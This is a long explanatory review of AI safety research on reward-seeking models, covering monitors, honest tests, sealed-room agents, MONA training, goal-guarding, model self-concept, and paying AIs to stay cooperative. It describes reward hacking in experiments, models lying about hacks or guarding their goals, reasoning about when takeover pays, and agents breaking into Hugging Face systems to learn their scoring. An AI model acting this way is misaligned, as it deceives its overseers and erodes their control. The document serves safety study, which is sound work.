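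The monitor also reports only what it expects people to reward. An attack might be too subtle for developers to recognize, even after careful inspection with help from other AIs. Reporting it would then bring no reward, so Mallen thinks the monitor plausibly wouldn't report it. A capable enough attacker might also find inputs that manipulate the monitor.

The protection disappears if the copies share a reward. If developers reward a team of ten agents and its monitor according to the value of the finished program, all eleven are in the same episode and have a reason to hide anything that would lower that reward. The monitor's selfishness is useful only if developers score it separately.

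### Why it should accept an honest test

In an honest test, developers isolate the AI and truthfully offer it high reward for behaving badly. In Mallen's version, the AI gets full control of its weights and training process inside a sealed container, and the developers see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. In Carlsmith's version, the AI gets credible evidence that being dishonest or harmful will earn reward on this episode. A trap instead relies on a fake opportunity, such as an escape route that leads nowhere, which a sufficiently advanced AI might recognize as fake.

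An on-episode reward seeker should accept an honest offer, since any retraining would come after the only episode it cares about. A schemer has to weigh the offer against whatever it could get later by keeping quiet. It is also hard to know what to offer a schemer, since its goal may be something that no amount of isolated computing power can provide.

But the AI has to believe the offer. Suppose that ordinary good behaviour earns it 0.6, the developers promise it 1 in the test, and it expects to get 0 if the promise is false. It should accept only if it thinks the promise is more than 60% likely to be true. Mallen sees good reasons for doubt. The developers might interrupt the AI as soon as it misbehaves and train against what it did, and they may have deceived it in other tests. They could build a reputation for keeping their word, or train the AI to be trusting, but neither is sure to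 work. If they train the behaviour away after each successful test, the AI may learn to disbelieve the next offer.

Carlsmith also points out that some reward seekers might care specifically about the training update strengthening their behaviour. If developers respond to bad behaviour in the test with an update that weakens it, such an AI never gets what it wanted, and it was right to distrust them. To test this AI honestly, developers would have to actually strengthen the bad behaviour, perhaps in a copy that they then discard.

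Mallen notes that, besides running these tests, developers can keep some of their best graders out of training and use them to look for reward hacking, experiment on earlier models, and watch for real attempts to seize the reward signal. He thinks it quite likely that they would notice some kind of misalignment before a reward seeker became dangerous, though they might not know which kind. But noticing the misalignment would not fix it, and a company racing its competitors might use the model anyway or keep training until the warning signs disappeared.

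The same willingness to do whatever earns reward makes it easier to find out what an AI can do. Carlsmith imagines asking a model to hack a computer so that a blue banana appears on the screen. People who don't know how to do this can still see whether the banana is there and reward the model accordingly. An on-episode reward seeker that can do it will, while a schemer might fail on purpose to hide its ability. Carlsmith allows that schemers may rarely try this for fear of getting caught, in which case the two would be closer in safety.

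Caring only about the current episode limits the danger less when people can't easily check the AI's work. An on-episode reward seeker asked for safety research will make it look as good as possible to the grader, but the research may still be bad. Carlsmith compares this to software written to impress a supervisor who knows nothing about programming. A schemer's research could be more like software written to steal from the company. Bad research from either AI could mislead people, but only the schemer is trying to make its research fail in a way that helps an AI takeover.

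### When the episode gets long

A key question for takeover risk, according to Mallen, is how long the AI thinks its episode lasts. An AI that gets its reward after building a single training environment is unlikely to disempower humanity first, but one that treats its entire deployment as an episode might find that taking over is the best way to get a high reward. Companies want AIs that can carry out long projects, and Carlsmith expects they may train AIs on very long episodes to get this ability.

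The table extends the earlier illustration to longer episodes. The last column gives the chance of success an immediate takeover would need to be worth attempting, assuming that success cuts the risk per step from 1% to 0.1% and failure leaves the agent with nothing.

| Steps in the episode | Expected reward at 1% risk | Expected reward at 0.1% risk | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39 | 49 | 80% |
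| 500 | 98 | 393 | 25% |
| 5,000 | 99 | 992 | 10% |
| No limit | 99 | 999 | 10% |

In a 5,000-step episode, the time limit makes almost no difference. If the agent has a 1% risk of losing its reward at each step while people control the reward, it can expect to keep it for about a hundred steps. In a much longer episode, it therefore has plenty to gain from a more secure arrangement. If people were more reliable, the episode could be longer before this became a problem.

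Training during deployment can also lengthen the episode. Carlsmith generally assumes that developers will keep sampling an AI's interactions with users, scoring them and updating the model. His example has a six-month limit only because training stops in July, so continuous training would remove that limit. The episode could still be short if developers scored each interaction separately and immediately. But they will sometimes want to wait to see the results, as in Byrnes's plan to let accountants look for fraud for a year before he presses the reward button. The AI would then have a reason to care, throughout that year, about everything that could affect the verdict.

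Developers who edit old rewards could make an AI's time horizon indefinitely long. The AI might come to care that the reward recorded in a database never changes, and it would then want to guard the database forever. Carlsmith wouldn't call this AI a reward-on-the-episode seeker, but he considers the two closely related and warns against revising rewards for this reason.

It is also unclear what an on-episode reward seeker does when nobody is giving it reward. Mallen thinks it might act as if it were still in training, by imagining the most likely way its situation could be part of a training episode. It would then care about reward over the length of that imagined episode. An AI doing a month-long job might reasonably conclude that the episode lasts a month, even if every episode in its real training lasted an hour.

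### An agent in a sealed room

If the danger comes from long horizons, designers can try to shorten them. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that maximizes reward only within an episode and cannot affect the outside world until the episode is over. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps get a reward of 0.

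The agent could gain power outside the room only through the operator, who can't act there until all the rewards for the episode have been given. Outside power is therefore useless to the agent, however intelligent it becomes. This works only if the room is very well sealed. Cohen and colleagues sketch a glass box inside two concrete boxes, separated by near-vacuums and shielded against radio waves. If air leaks into either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole apparatus with the operator inside. They say the operator's job would be less dangerous than a coal miner's or an astronaut's.

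The agent could still defeat the purpose of the room by forming the wrong idea about its reward. As in the example of the box and the camera, it might suspect that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, not the number the operator typed. It could then try to trick the operator into doing something after leaving the room that would lead someone to alter the memory.

Cohen and colleagues respond by biasing the agent towards models of the world that need little memory to predict an episode's rewards. A model that uses ℓ memory cells during the episode gets a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, ten extra cells cut the weight by a factor of about a thousand. A model that treats the outside world as frozen during the episode should need fewer cells than one that tracks what people outside are doing. Cohen and colleagues prove that as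 β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1.

The proof assumes that every harmful model accurate enough to fit the evidence needs more memory than a true model of the world. To show that this can be tested, the paper looks at successful game-playing agents and finds that those in larger environments tended to use larger neural networks, though it doesn't claim that this settles the matter. The proof also assumes that nobody tampers with the computer and that the agent's list of possible worlds includes the true one. That list would have to be so long that no real computer could run the agent.

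The second half of the result is that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who takes over for some episodes to show it what to do. But the agent might not be safe before then. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that it would learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), which presents the same agent, also makes only informal claims about this period.

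An agent that is indifferent to the outside world can still give bad advice. It wants to convince the operator, so it might offer a persuasive but wrong answer. Cohen and colleagues think people could discover such errors and try again. They take blackmail more seriously, since the agent could threaten to cause harm outside unless it gets a high reward. They argue that the operator could defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing. The design is for an adviser that people consult behind a locked door, so these arguments would not apply to an agent that spends weeks working on the internet.

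### Rewarding one step at a time

Training can also shorten the horizon without a sealed room. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, proposed a method called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it, so training can favour a harmful early step that pays off later. MONA gives each action credit only for

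immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The agent can still carry out long plans, but the foresight comes from the overseer, and training has no reason to favour a strategy whose steps look useless or suspicious. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has one only for the current state, reward and approval. It may still have a reason to mislead the overseer about the current step.

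The researchers tested this in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a coding problem and then wrote code to pass them. It got credit for correct tests, even if they were far too easy. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests followed by bad code that passed them. It got high measured reward but did poorly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, it got less measured reward but wrote better code. Both versions tried writing trivial tests and bad code during training, but only ordinary training reinforced this.

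In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The model with ordinary training learned to pass the nationality to itself through the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but wrote that an otherwise identical English applicant's thin margin needed "careful consideration". When the researchers switched the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance did not, and it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

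The third setting closely resembles Cohen's camera example. An agent on a small grid gets 1 point for pushing a block into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step it takes. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a block go in. Agents that planned far enough ahead used a block to obstruct the camera, then pushed both blocks into the hole and collected the reward twice, but the MONA agent did not. With less accurate approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, but even with a lot of noise the researchers could find a horizon at which it did well without cheating. This is a toy problem, and the result follows fairly directly from the theorem. The language-model results are more informative, though their episodes had only two steps.

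The source of the approval was crucial. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish each application and used its result as the approval. The cheating came back because the model being trained learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a step looks sensible without waiting to see what it leads to. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces the grid experiment, describes a range of ways to construct approval. As approval depends more on outcomes, MONA's guarantees may weaken until the method recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

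MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the coding task, the model could still store the expected answers when writing the code. MONA also reduces performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a winning move that baffled top players, and an overseer who couldn't see the point of such a move wouldn't have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems and would rather improve monitoring first. They also note that a model that had become disposed to cheat for some other reason might cheat anyway.

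### An AI that cares about a single action

Mallen takes the idea further with what he calls a return-on-the-action seeker. The return on an action at time t is the reward that follows it, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. In basic policy-gradient training, the return determines how strongly the update reinforces the action. A return-on-the-action seeker chooses each action only for the return on that action.

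Language models usually get a single reward at the end of an episode. Mallen treats the return on every action as equal to that reward, so an AI that cares only about the return on its current action behaves the same as an on-episode reward seeker, and training can't distinguish them. Training with MONA can, because it rewards each step separately. In the coding experiment, the step that writes the tests earns no extra reward if the code later scores well, so an AI that cares only about that step has no reason to make the tests easy.

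Mallen thinks this AI might be safer because taking over the world in one action would be nearly impossible. In a longer plot, the AI would have to take risks in many actions to benefit other actions. He is wary of relying on this, since an AI that gained control of the reward system could use few resources to reward the actions that had helped it do so.

He also suggests that developers could keep such an AI useful by training it with MONA, then setting the approval to zero for real work and telling the AI they have done so. Each action's return would again equal the final reward, and the actions would work together to earn it. In normal use this AI would act exactly like an on-episode reward seeker, so it could be safer only in the rare case where one of its actions could seize the reward system.

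MONA might not produce an AI like this. Mallen says that it favours return-on-the-action seekers over on-episode ones but could equally produce a mix of other motives. He also finds such an AI somewhat less plausible if each action is a single token (a word or part of a word), because it would need something like a separate aim for every token it writes. He thinks it could, however, reuse most of its reasoning from one token to the next.

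## Whether training would produce a short or a long horizon

The reassuring argument about reward seekers applies only to an AI that cares solely about reward in the current episode. A beyond-episode reward seeker also wants reward in other episodes, such as those run by copies with the same weights. It therefore has a reason to help its copies seize the reward channel, and to hide its motives so that developers keep using it. In a 2026 analysis, Anders Cairns Woodruff, working with Alex Mallen, calls such an AI essentially a schemer. Woodruff thinks training is somewhat more likely to produce an AI that cares only about the current episode, largely because caring about other episodes reduces the reward an AI earns when episodes affect one another.

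### Confessing to a hack

In Woodruff's example, developers again ask a model whether it cheated and reward it separately for its answer. Suppose, for illustration, that storing the test answers earned the model 13, when honest work would have earned 8, and that admitting this earns 1 and denying it 0. The model expects that if it confesses, developers will repair the tests and it won't be able to use the trick in 1,000 later episodes.

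An on-episode reward seeker confesses because confessing earns 1 point in the current episode and lying earns 0. A beyond-episode reward seeker lies because it also counts the extra 5 points that lying would preserve in each of 1,000 later episodes. Even if it sees only a 1% chance that a confession would lead to a repair, lying saves an expected 50 points and gives up 1.

Suppose the model confesses in one attempt and lies in another. The average reward is 0.5, so the confession gets a factor of +0.5 in the update and the lie gets −0.5. The lie saves points in other episodes, but those points strengthen the coding behaviour that earned them, not the lie. Over many such questions, training should weaken the model's concern for other episodes.

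This depends on a grader that can catch the lie, since a denial that fools it gets as much reward as a confession. The update also strengthens ordinary honesty, because honesty would have led to the same answer. Woodruff isn't sure developers would use confessions to repair their tests, but suspects it would be hard to convince a model that they won't.

The same pressure appears when several copies of a model work on one codebase, which companies will probably train them to do because it is useful. If each copy earns reward for its own part, a copy that stops to help another loses time and gains no reward. A copy might also try to help future episodes by making a grader more lenient or leaving hints. Doing so risks a penalty from a monitor and uses up actions, which lowers the current episode's score even if the plan works.

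Some training methods go further and make attempts at the same task compete. In the date-sorting example, training reinforced the attempt that scored 13 only because the other scored 8. If the better attempt could pass its solution to the other, both would score 13 and neither would get any reinforcement. In an essay for Redwood Research, Mallen points out that such methods could even favour an AI that sabotages the other attempts. Such an AI would be poorly suited to joining a conspiracy.

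All of this assumes that developers reward each copy separately. Woodruff expects them to, because separate rewards give clearer feedback about particular actions. But *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* raises the possibility that training agents to cooperate teaches them to give up their own reward when the group gains more. Helping each other is still on-episode behaviour while the agents share one reward, but they may learn a general habit of putting the group first and carry it into settings where their rewards are separate.

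For now, most episodes probably don't affect one another enough for either pressure to be strong. OpenAI intends its agents to stay isolated from one another in most training and evaluation, and lets them delegate work to other agents in only a fraction of cases.

### Why a wider concern might come first

Before reinforcement learning begins, a model learns from a lot of text that refers to an AI by a single name, as though all its copies were one individual. Developers may then train it to have a consistent character in every conversation. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, for example, is meant to give Claude a stable sense of identity. If most reinforcement learning comes after this, then when the model first reasons about how to get "me" a high score, "me" may already refer to all of its copies. As weak evidence for this, Woodruff cites a reward-hacking model that weakened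 a classifier meant for other episodes.

Training in isolated episodes does little to correct this. If nothing the model does while sorting dates can affect another episode, both kinds of reward seeker will write the same function and receive the same update. The beyond-episode kind makes equally good choices, though it may waste a little time thinking about other episodes, which matters if developers penalize long reasoning.

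Carlsmith describes how a long horizon could form even earlier. A model trained to collect gold coins might come to want coins over all time before it knows that other episodes exist, because that goal works just as well in training as wanting coins now. This seems less likely for a reward seeker, since a model that understands how its reward is produced probably has some idea of where an episode ends.

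Developers can also encourage long-term goals more directly. In *Two concepts of an episode*, a section of *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith imagines a company that immediately rewards actions that look good for its long-term profit. If the company judges those actions well enough, a model that cares about long-term profit could get more reward than one that thinks only about its grade. Such a model would have a long horizon but would not be a reward seeker.

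### Behaving well to protect a goal

A beyond-episode reward seeker that understands its training has a third option when someone asks about the hack. It can see that lying would earn less reward and lead to an update that weakens its concern for other episodes. So it confesses, accepts that the hack will stop working, and preserves its goal to act on when doing so is safer. Woodruff calls this goal-guarding. The update has the same effect here as when an on-episode reward seeker confesses: it strengthens whichever motive produced the answer.

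Woodruff expects early training to produce models that care about reward beyond the current episode but don't yet protect that concern from further training. Later training would then either narrow their concern to the current episode or teach them to protect the broader one. To do so, a model has to understand how training is changing it, plan around that, and carry out the plan without too many mistakes.

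There are two reasons to think the goal would often change first. One is that a small update might be enough to turn a beyond-episode reward seeker into an on-episode one, because it may need only a narrower idea of whose reward counts, while an AI that wants paperclips would need a new goal. The other is that the beyond-episode reward seeker has more temptation to misbehave during training. An AI that wants paperclips knows it can't get any during training, so it has no reason to misbehave, but an AI that wants reward for its copies can get some by covering for one of them. Each time it does, training has another chance to change it.

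Some beyond-episode reward seekers wouldn't try to protect their goal. A model that cared about the reward of every copy running today, but not about anything next month, would have no reason to resist a change to its motives that mattered only next month. Mallen also argues that a schemer needs an extra piece of reasoning, roughly "seek reward only while it serves my long-term goal", which may weaken if the model never uses it in training.

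On the other hand, a reward seeker has an advantage over other schemers because it already pays close attention to how people judge it. If the wider goal forms first, it also has the advantage of already being in place. Developers may then favour it without meaning to, since it will try to pass their tests, while an on-episode reward seeker has no stake in being chosen. Suppose developers test 50 models of each kind and catch 80% of the on-episode reward seekers but only 20% of the goal-guarding ones. Ten on-episode reward seekers and 40 goal-guarding models would pass, so 80% of the models that passed would have the more dangerous goal.

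An on-episode reward seeker could also easily come to care about other episodes, because the two goals differ so little. If it starts to care about them slightly, it will behave almost the same in an isolated episode, so its current goal gives it little reason to resist the change and training does little to prevent it. Notes passed between copies might cause such a change during deployment, after most tests are over.

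### What models count as themselves

Experiments on how models think about their identity are relevant if the scope of a reward seeker's concern depends on what it takes itself to be. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained versions of five openly available models on different ideas of the self, using 1,200 short dialogues for each idea. For example, one version of each model learned that it was its weights, and another that it was a single running process, or instance. The dialogues expressed no preferences about what should happen to that self. The researchers then told the models about an identical copy running elsewhere and asked whether that copy was them. They also asked the models to approve being shut down and replaced, or the making of a copy that the task didn't need.

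| What the model learned that it is | Says an identical copy is "me" | Approves an identical replacement | Approves an unrelated replacement | Approves an unneeded copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Its weights | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| Its model family | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% |
| Its goal | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| Its preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% |
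| This instance | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% |

The first row is some evidence against the idea that ordinary training already leads models to see all their copies as one self. These five models almost never did, although a model can deny being its copy and still want the copy to score well. The other rows suggest that how a model sees itself is easy to change, since each version needed only 150 training updates. Hao and Ho also let the models configure a successor. Those without extra training had it follow the human operator 96% of the time, while those that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so less than half the time.

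These were stated choices in imagined situations, and none involved reward. Hao and Ho ran each training setup only once, and before its extra training, one of the five models refused to answer most questions about its own deployment. Their results are better evidence that training can change a model's idea of itself than that the model would act on that idea.

Two other experiments suggest the same thing. *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* describes a survey in which five models each received an identity in their instructions and then rated how much they would like to switch to another. Models given a self-contradictory identity still gave it the highest average rating in 36 of 48 comparisons, mainly because GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 always preferred whatever identity they had been given. Claude Opus 4.6 often noticed the contradictions but sometimes explained them away, and the survey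 found no case where it did this for an identity that wasn't its own. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models false names and found that those more convinced they were Claude showed a stronger preference for Claude. They acknowledge that a liking for Claude might instead have made the false name easier to accept.

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) measured how often five models comforted, helped or protected other agents. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so more often for agents from their own model family, while Grok 4.3 did so less often. Averaged over all the settings, the difference was at most 13 percentage points for any model.

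An agent can favour its own group without seeing the group as itself. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, gave agents arbitrary group labels and had them share points. The labels alone had a large effect only when the agents lost nothing by giving points away. Once they could keep the points, the favouritism largely disappeared unless they had seen members of their group favour each other. The labels meant nothing to the agents beforehand, unlike a model's own name, so the result doesn't rule out a model having a real attachment to its own family of models.

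Cooperation between copies is also weak evidence of a shared goal. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. With no information about the other player, eight of the nine models defected essentially every time. When told how similar the other player's decisions were to their own, six of the nine never cooperated at 0% similarity but always cooperated once similarity reached some level between 60% and 80%.

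A purely selfish player can have reason to cooperate. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. If the other player will make the same choice with probability s and will otherwise defect, cooperating yields 3s on average and defecting yields 2, so cooperating is better when s is above two-thirds. Kundu and colleagues found that the models' written reasoning relied heavily on their own payoff and rarely on the total for both players. Two on-episode reward seekers could therefore cooperate if they reasoned this way, though GPT-5.4 mini defected even when told that the other player was 100% similar.

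### Agents that gave up their own scores

In 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mostly to learn how the test was scoring them. According to *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an investigator's account, agents often risked failing their own tasks so that the others could learn something. Several agents volunteered and ended their runs early. This is hard to reconcile with an AI that seeks only the reward from its current episode.

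The agents that sacrificed themselves may have had little to lose, though. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes agents recruiting peers that were near the end of their runs or had already seen forbidden answers. One agent concluded that its own utility might already be near zero, which made sacrifice "rational". A pure on-episode reward seeker with nothing left to lose would have no reason to refuse or to volunteer. Some other motive must have led these agents to volunteer, but even a very weak one is enough when the sacrifice is so small.

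Cassel and colleagues suggest that the agents may have seen the whole swarm as themselves, and so sacrificed reward for a larger self. They think it is equally unclear whether the agents acted out of concern for each other. *Self sacrifice in an AI agent swarm is individually rational* explains how training could produce such behavior. If agents help only those with the same disposition, the help they receive can outweigh the reward they give up, and training will then strengthen the disposition. If they help everyone, selfish agents receive help without giving up any reward, and so do better. The Q-learning agents that gave points to the next day's agent may have learned to do so in a similar way.

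### How likely each kind is

Woodruff gives tentative credences for which of three kinds of reward seeker a near-future model would be, assuming it seeks reward at all.

| Kind of reward seeker | What it does when asked about a hack | Woodruff's credence |
|---|---|---|
| On-episode | Confesses, because that earns more now | 55% |
| Beyond-episode, protects its goal | Confesses, to avoid being changed | 25% |
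| Beyond-episode, does not protect its goal | Lies, to preserve the hack for later | 20% |

These numbers are one researcher's judgements, not the results of a formula or experiment. Woodruff favours the on-episode kind mainly because near-future models probably won't be good at protecting their goals, their sense of self seems easy to change, and their training episodes will probably interact to some extent. Even so, the two beyond-episode kinds total 45%, which is too high for developers to rely on a short horizon. Woodruff adds that models in the last group may be somewhat incoherent, as current ones are, which could make it harder for them to carry out a long plan.

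More interaction between training episodes should shrink the last group, since lying would start to lower its reward. Whether those models would become safer depends on how training responds when a goal and a strategy fail together. Training might change the goal, which would produce on-episode reward seekers, or only the strategy, which would produce models that protect their goal. Researchers could test this by making a model care about other episodes, penalizing it for acting on that concern, and then checking whether the concern returns when the penalty is removed.

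Better evidence about how models see themselves before reinforcement learning would also shift the estimate. Hao and Ho's results on untrained models give some support to a short horizon. So does the behavior of Claude Opus 4.6, which occasionally expresses concern about a conversation ending, as if it partly identified with that single instance. More speculatively, Woodruff suggests that a model that thinks carefully about its goals may decide that the boundary between episodes is arbitrary and start to care about reward in other episodes too.

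## When a reward seeker could be satisfied cheaply

Developers can't count on a short horizon, but they can make cooperation more attractive. In a 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Mallen proposes "satiation", which means giving AIs nearly everything they want that is easy to grant, as long as developers don't catch them undermining human control. For example, an AI that wants reward would get close to the maximum on every task, even for mediocre work, but would lose that reward if developers caught it disabling a monitor.

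Mallen compares the desire for reward to hunger. Evolution made people care a lot about food, and they can still be good people. But almost anyone who had to lie or steal to eat would probably do it, so most stable societies try to give people an honest way to get food. Similarly, an AI's appetite for reward becomes dangerous when the best way to satisfy it is to get around the people in charge.

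Mallen compares a reward-seeking AI to a hungry dog. A hungry dog will work harder for treats, which helps the trainer as long as the trainer controls the food and can see what the dog is doing. If the dog is out of sight, or has found a spilled bag of food, its hunger makes it less cooperative. Mallen thinks AI safety research is like training a dog that is out of sight, because people often can't tell whether the research is any good. An AI that is hungry for reward will then work on making the research look good.

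### What a high score costs

The cost of satisfying a reward seeker depends on what it wants done with its score. If it only wants a grader to give it a high score, developers can have the grader do so. If it wants the score to enter a real training update, developers can compute an update with a reward of 1 and never deploy the updated weights. Mallen estimates that computing these updates for everything an AI writes would add about 70% to the cost of running it. The added cost might not matter much for an AI that spends most of its time waiting for large experiments to finish.

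An AI that specifically wants its behaviour *strengthened* is slightly harder to satisfy. If every attempt gets a reward of 1 and the baseline in the update formula is the average reward, the update changes nothing, so developers would have to set the baseline lower. They could do this in a copy of the AI and then discard the copy, as in an honest test.

Discarding the copy works only if the AI doesn't care which weights are deployed. An influence seeker does care, and it may want to do the company's most important work. Developers could satisfy it only by giving it influence that they may want to withhold, so Mallen, in his essay on risks from fitness seekers, considers it difficult to accommodate.

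Some other wants are harder to satisfy than they sound. An AI might want reward only because reward leads to long-term power. Or it might respond to rewards that developers don't control, which someone far away or in the future could give it. It is less clear whether a beyond-episode reward seeker would be easy to satisfy. Developers can reward every copy that is running today, but if the AI also cares about copies that will run in thirty years, it has to trust the company's future employees to reward those.

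### When cooperation is the better bet

Mallen's argument gives a simple rule for when satiation should work. Let a failed takeover be worth 0 to the AI and a successful one be worth 1. On that scale, S is the value of what developers give it for cooperating, and q is its confidence that they will pay. If p is its chance of success in a takeover attempt, and an unpaid promise is worth 0, it does better by cooperating as long as

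p < q × S

If S is 0.99 and q is 0.95, then q × S is about 0.94, so the AI should attempt a takeover only if it thinks its chance of success is above 94%. An unsatiated AI that expects 0.40 from honest work should attempt one if it thinks its chance is above 40%.

| What the AI is offered | Value if paid (S) | Confidence in payment (q) | Takeover is worth trying above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grading | 0.40 | 1 | 40% |
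| Satiation, and it trusts the offer | 0.99 | 0.95 | 94% |
| A less satisfying payment, and it trusts the offer | 0.70 | 0.95 | 67% |
| Satiation, but it half believes the offer | 0.99 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Satiation, but it mostly disbelieves the offer | 0.99 | 0.30 | 30% |

Satiation looks worse than ordinary grading in the last row because the rule counts a broken promise as zero. If developers who broke their promise still graded the work as usual, the AI would expect 0.30 × 0.99 + 0.70 × 0.40, or about 0.58.

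As p approaches 1, takeover eventually becomes worth more than the offer, because q × S stays below 1 if the AI has any doubt about payment or if the payment falls at all short of what a takeover would bring. To outweigh a 99.9% chance of winning, the offer would have to be worth more than 0.999, so the AI would have to be more than 99.9% confident that its developers would pay. If the offer is worth 0.94, this AI gains only about 0.06 by taking over, but its aims give it no reason to pass up even a small gain. Mallen accepts this and proposes satiation only for the period before AI becomes wildly superintelligent. He finds it somewhat implausible that such an AI would stay content under human control unless it was mostly aligned.

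*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raises a related problem. An AI that is never quite certain it has achieved its goal will prefer to use the universe's resources to become slightly more certain. Cohen's agent, which guards against comets hitting its camera, has the same motive.

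A satiated AI with an offer worth 0.94 out of a possible 1 would take the missing 0.06 if it could do so without any sacrifice or risk. But an attempt with an 80% chance of success would lower its expected value from 0.94 to 0.80. Wanting a more certain reward therefore gives the AI a reason to behave as long as people are a more reliable source of reward than force, but a reason to take over once force becomes more reliable.

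The rule assumes that the AI either cooperates fully or risks everything on one takeover attempt. It might instead make its reward more certain in a small, low-risk way, such as by quietly changing the code that records its score. So a high threshold for takeover doesn't rule out minor tampering.

### Why small payments might be enough

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) reaches a very similar rule for AIs that could want anything, including paperclips. It proposes training AIs so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the last. The suggested way of valuing money is

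u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how quickly more money stops mattering. However rich the AI gets, u never exceeds 1.

Suppose α is 0.01, the AI has a 50% chance of a successful rebellion that would make it enormously rich, and it thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise. They need to offer an amount x for which

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50

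An offer of about $394 is enough, which is equivalent to a wage of roughly 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year. If α were ten thousand times smaller, the offer would have to be about $3.94 million, which might still be affordable for an AI that does very valuable work. An AI that valued every dollar equally would demand more than half the universe.

Capping reward at 1 already limits what an AI can gain in one episode, so an on-episode reward seeker might not need this special training. The cap helps less if the AI adds up reward over a very long future, as in the earlier examples of agents defending their reward channels. Forethought recommends rewarding every running copy separately, since it may be unclear how much the copies care about one another.

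Making an AI too risk-averse can also be dangerous. Suppose it can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. The AI with an α of 0.01 cooperates, but a much more risk-averse one would try to steal the $10. People could avoid tempting it by making the payment for cooperating more certain, but making that payment larger wouldn't help much.

### Finding out what the AI would accept

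Developers don't know S in advance. Mallen proposes finding a suitable payment by giving the AI real choices and honouring them:

1. Pick a task typical of the AI's work. Choose a neutral outcome for an AI that developers catch misbehaving, such as the average reward over the last 10,000 steps of training.
2. Offer the AI either a guaranteed payment or a gamble. The gamble might give it a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most and a 1% chance of the neutral outcome. Developers can add a small bonus for good work to the guaranteed payment.
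3. Adjust the payment until the AI is roughly indifferent between the two.
4. Repeat this on other tasks, because the AI may want something different when it is chatting from what it wants when it is coding.

In this experiment, the gamble stands in for a takeover attempt. If the AI is indifferent between the payment and the gamble, the payment is worth 0.99 to it on a scale from the neutral outcome to its favourite cheap outcome. Mallen prefers to start the scale at a neutral outcome rather than the worst one available because he doesn't want the procedure to work as a threat.

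There might be no guaranteed payment that the AI prefers to the gamble. In that case, Mallen suggests paying it with a better gamble. A cooperative AI would get its favourite outcome with probability

0.99 + 0.01 × task score

and an AI that developers caught subverting their control would get nothing. A score of 0.6 on the task would give it a 99.6% chance, so it would always do at least as well as with the original gamble, and slightly better if it worked well.

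The method has some major limitations. It offers only things that are easy to provide, so an AI that secretly wants to run the world could accept a payment in every round without revealing that goal. The odds are also artificial, and a model might respond sensibly to a stated 1% risk of losing a gamble but badly underestimate its risk of failing at a takeover. Mallen sees hints of this in current AIs, which confidently attempt problems too ambitious for them to complete reliably in one go.

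The procedure also assumes that developers can satisfy the AI separately on each task, as they could with an on-episode reward seeker. If every copy wanted the company to store its weights permanently, developers couldn't honestly offer this in one trial and withhold it in the next. They would have to rely more on what the AI said it wanted, or on its answers to hypothetical questions.

Mallen tried an informal version on Claude Opus 4.6 through its chat interface. He pasted in a draft of his essay and asked a question about the Stamp Act and the American Revolution. The model could choose either a $50 donation to a charity, plus $5 if it answered well, or a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In one of the two attempts he published, the model said it wasn't confident that it had stable preferences, but it chose the donation. In the other, it declined to choose, and a summary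 of its reasoning included "I'm not a reward-seeker that secretly wants a number to go up."

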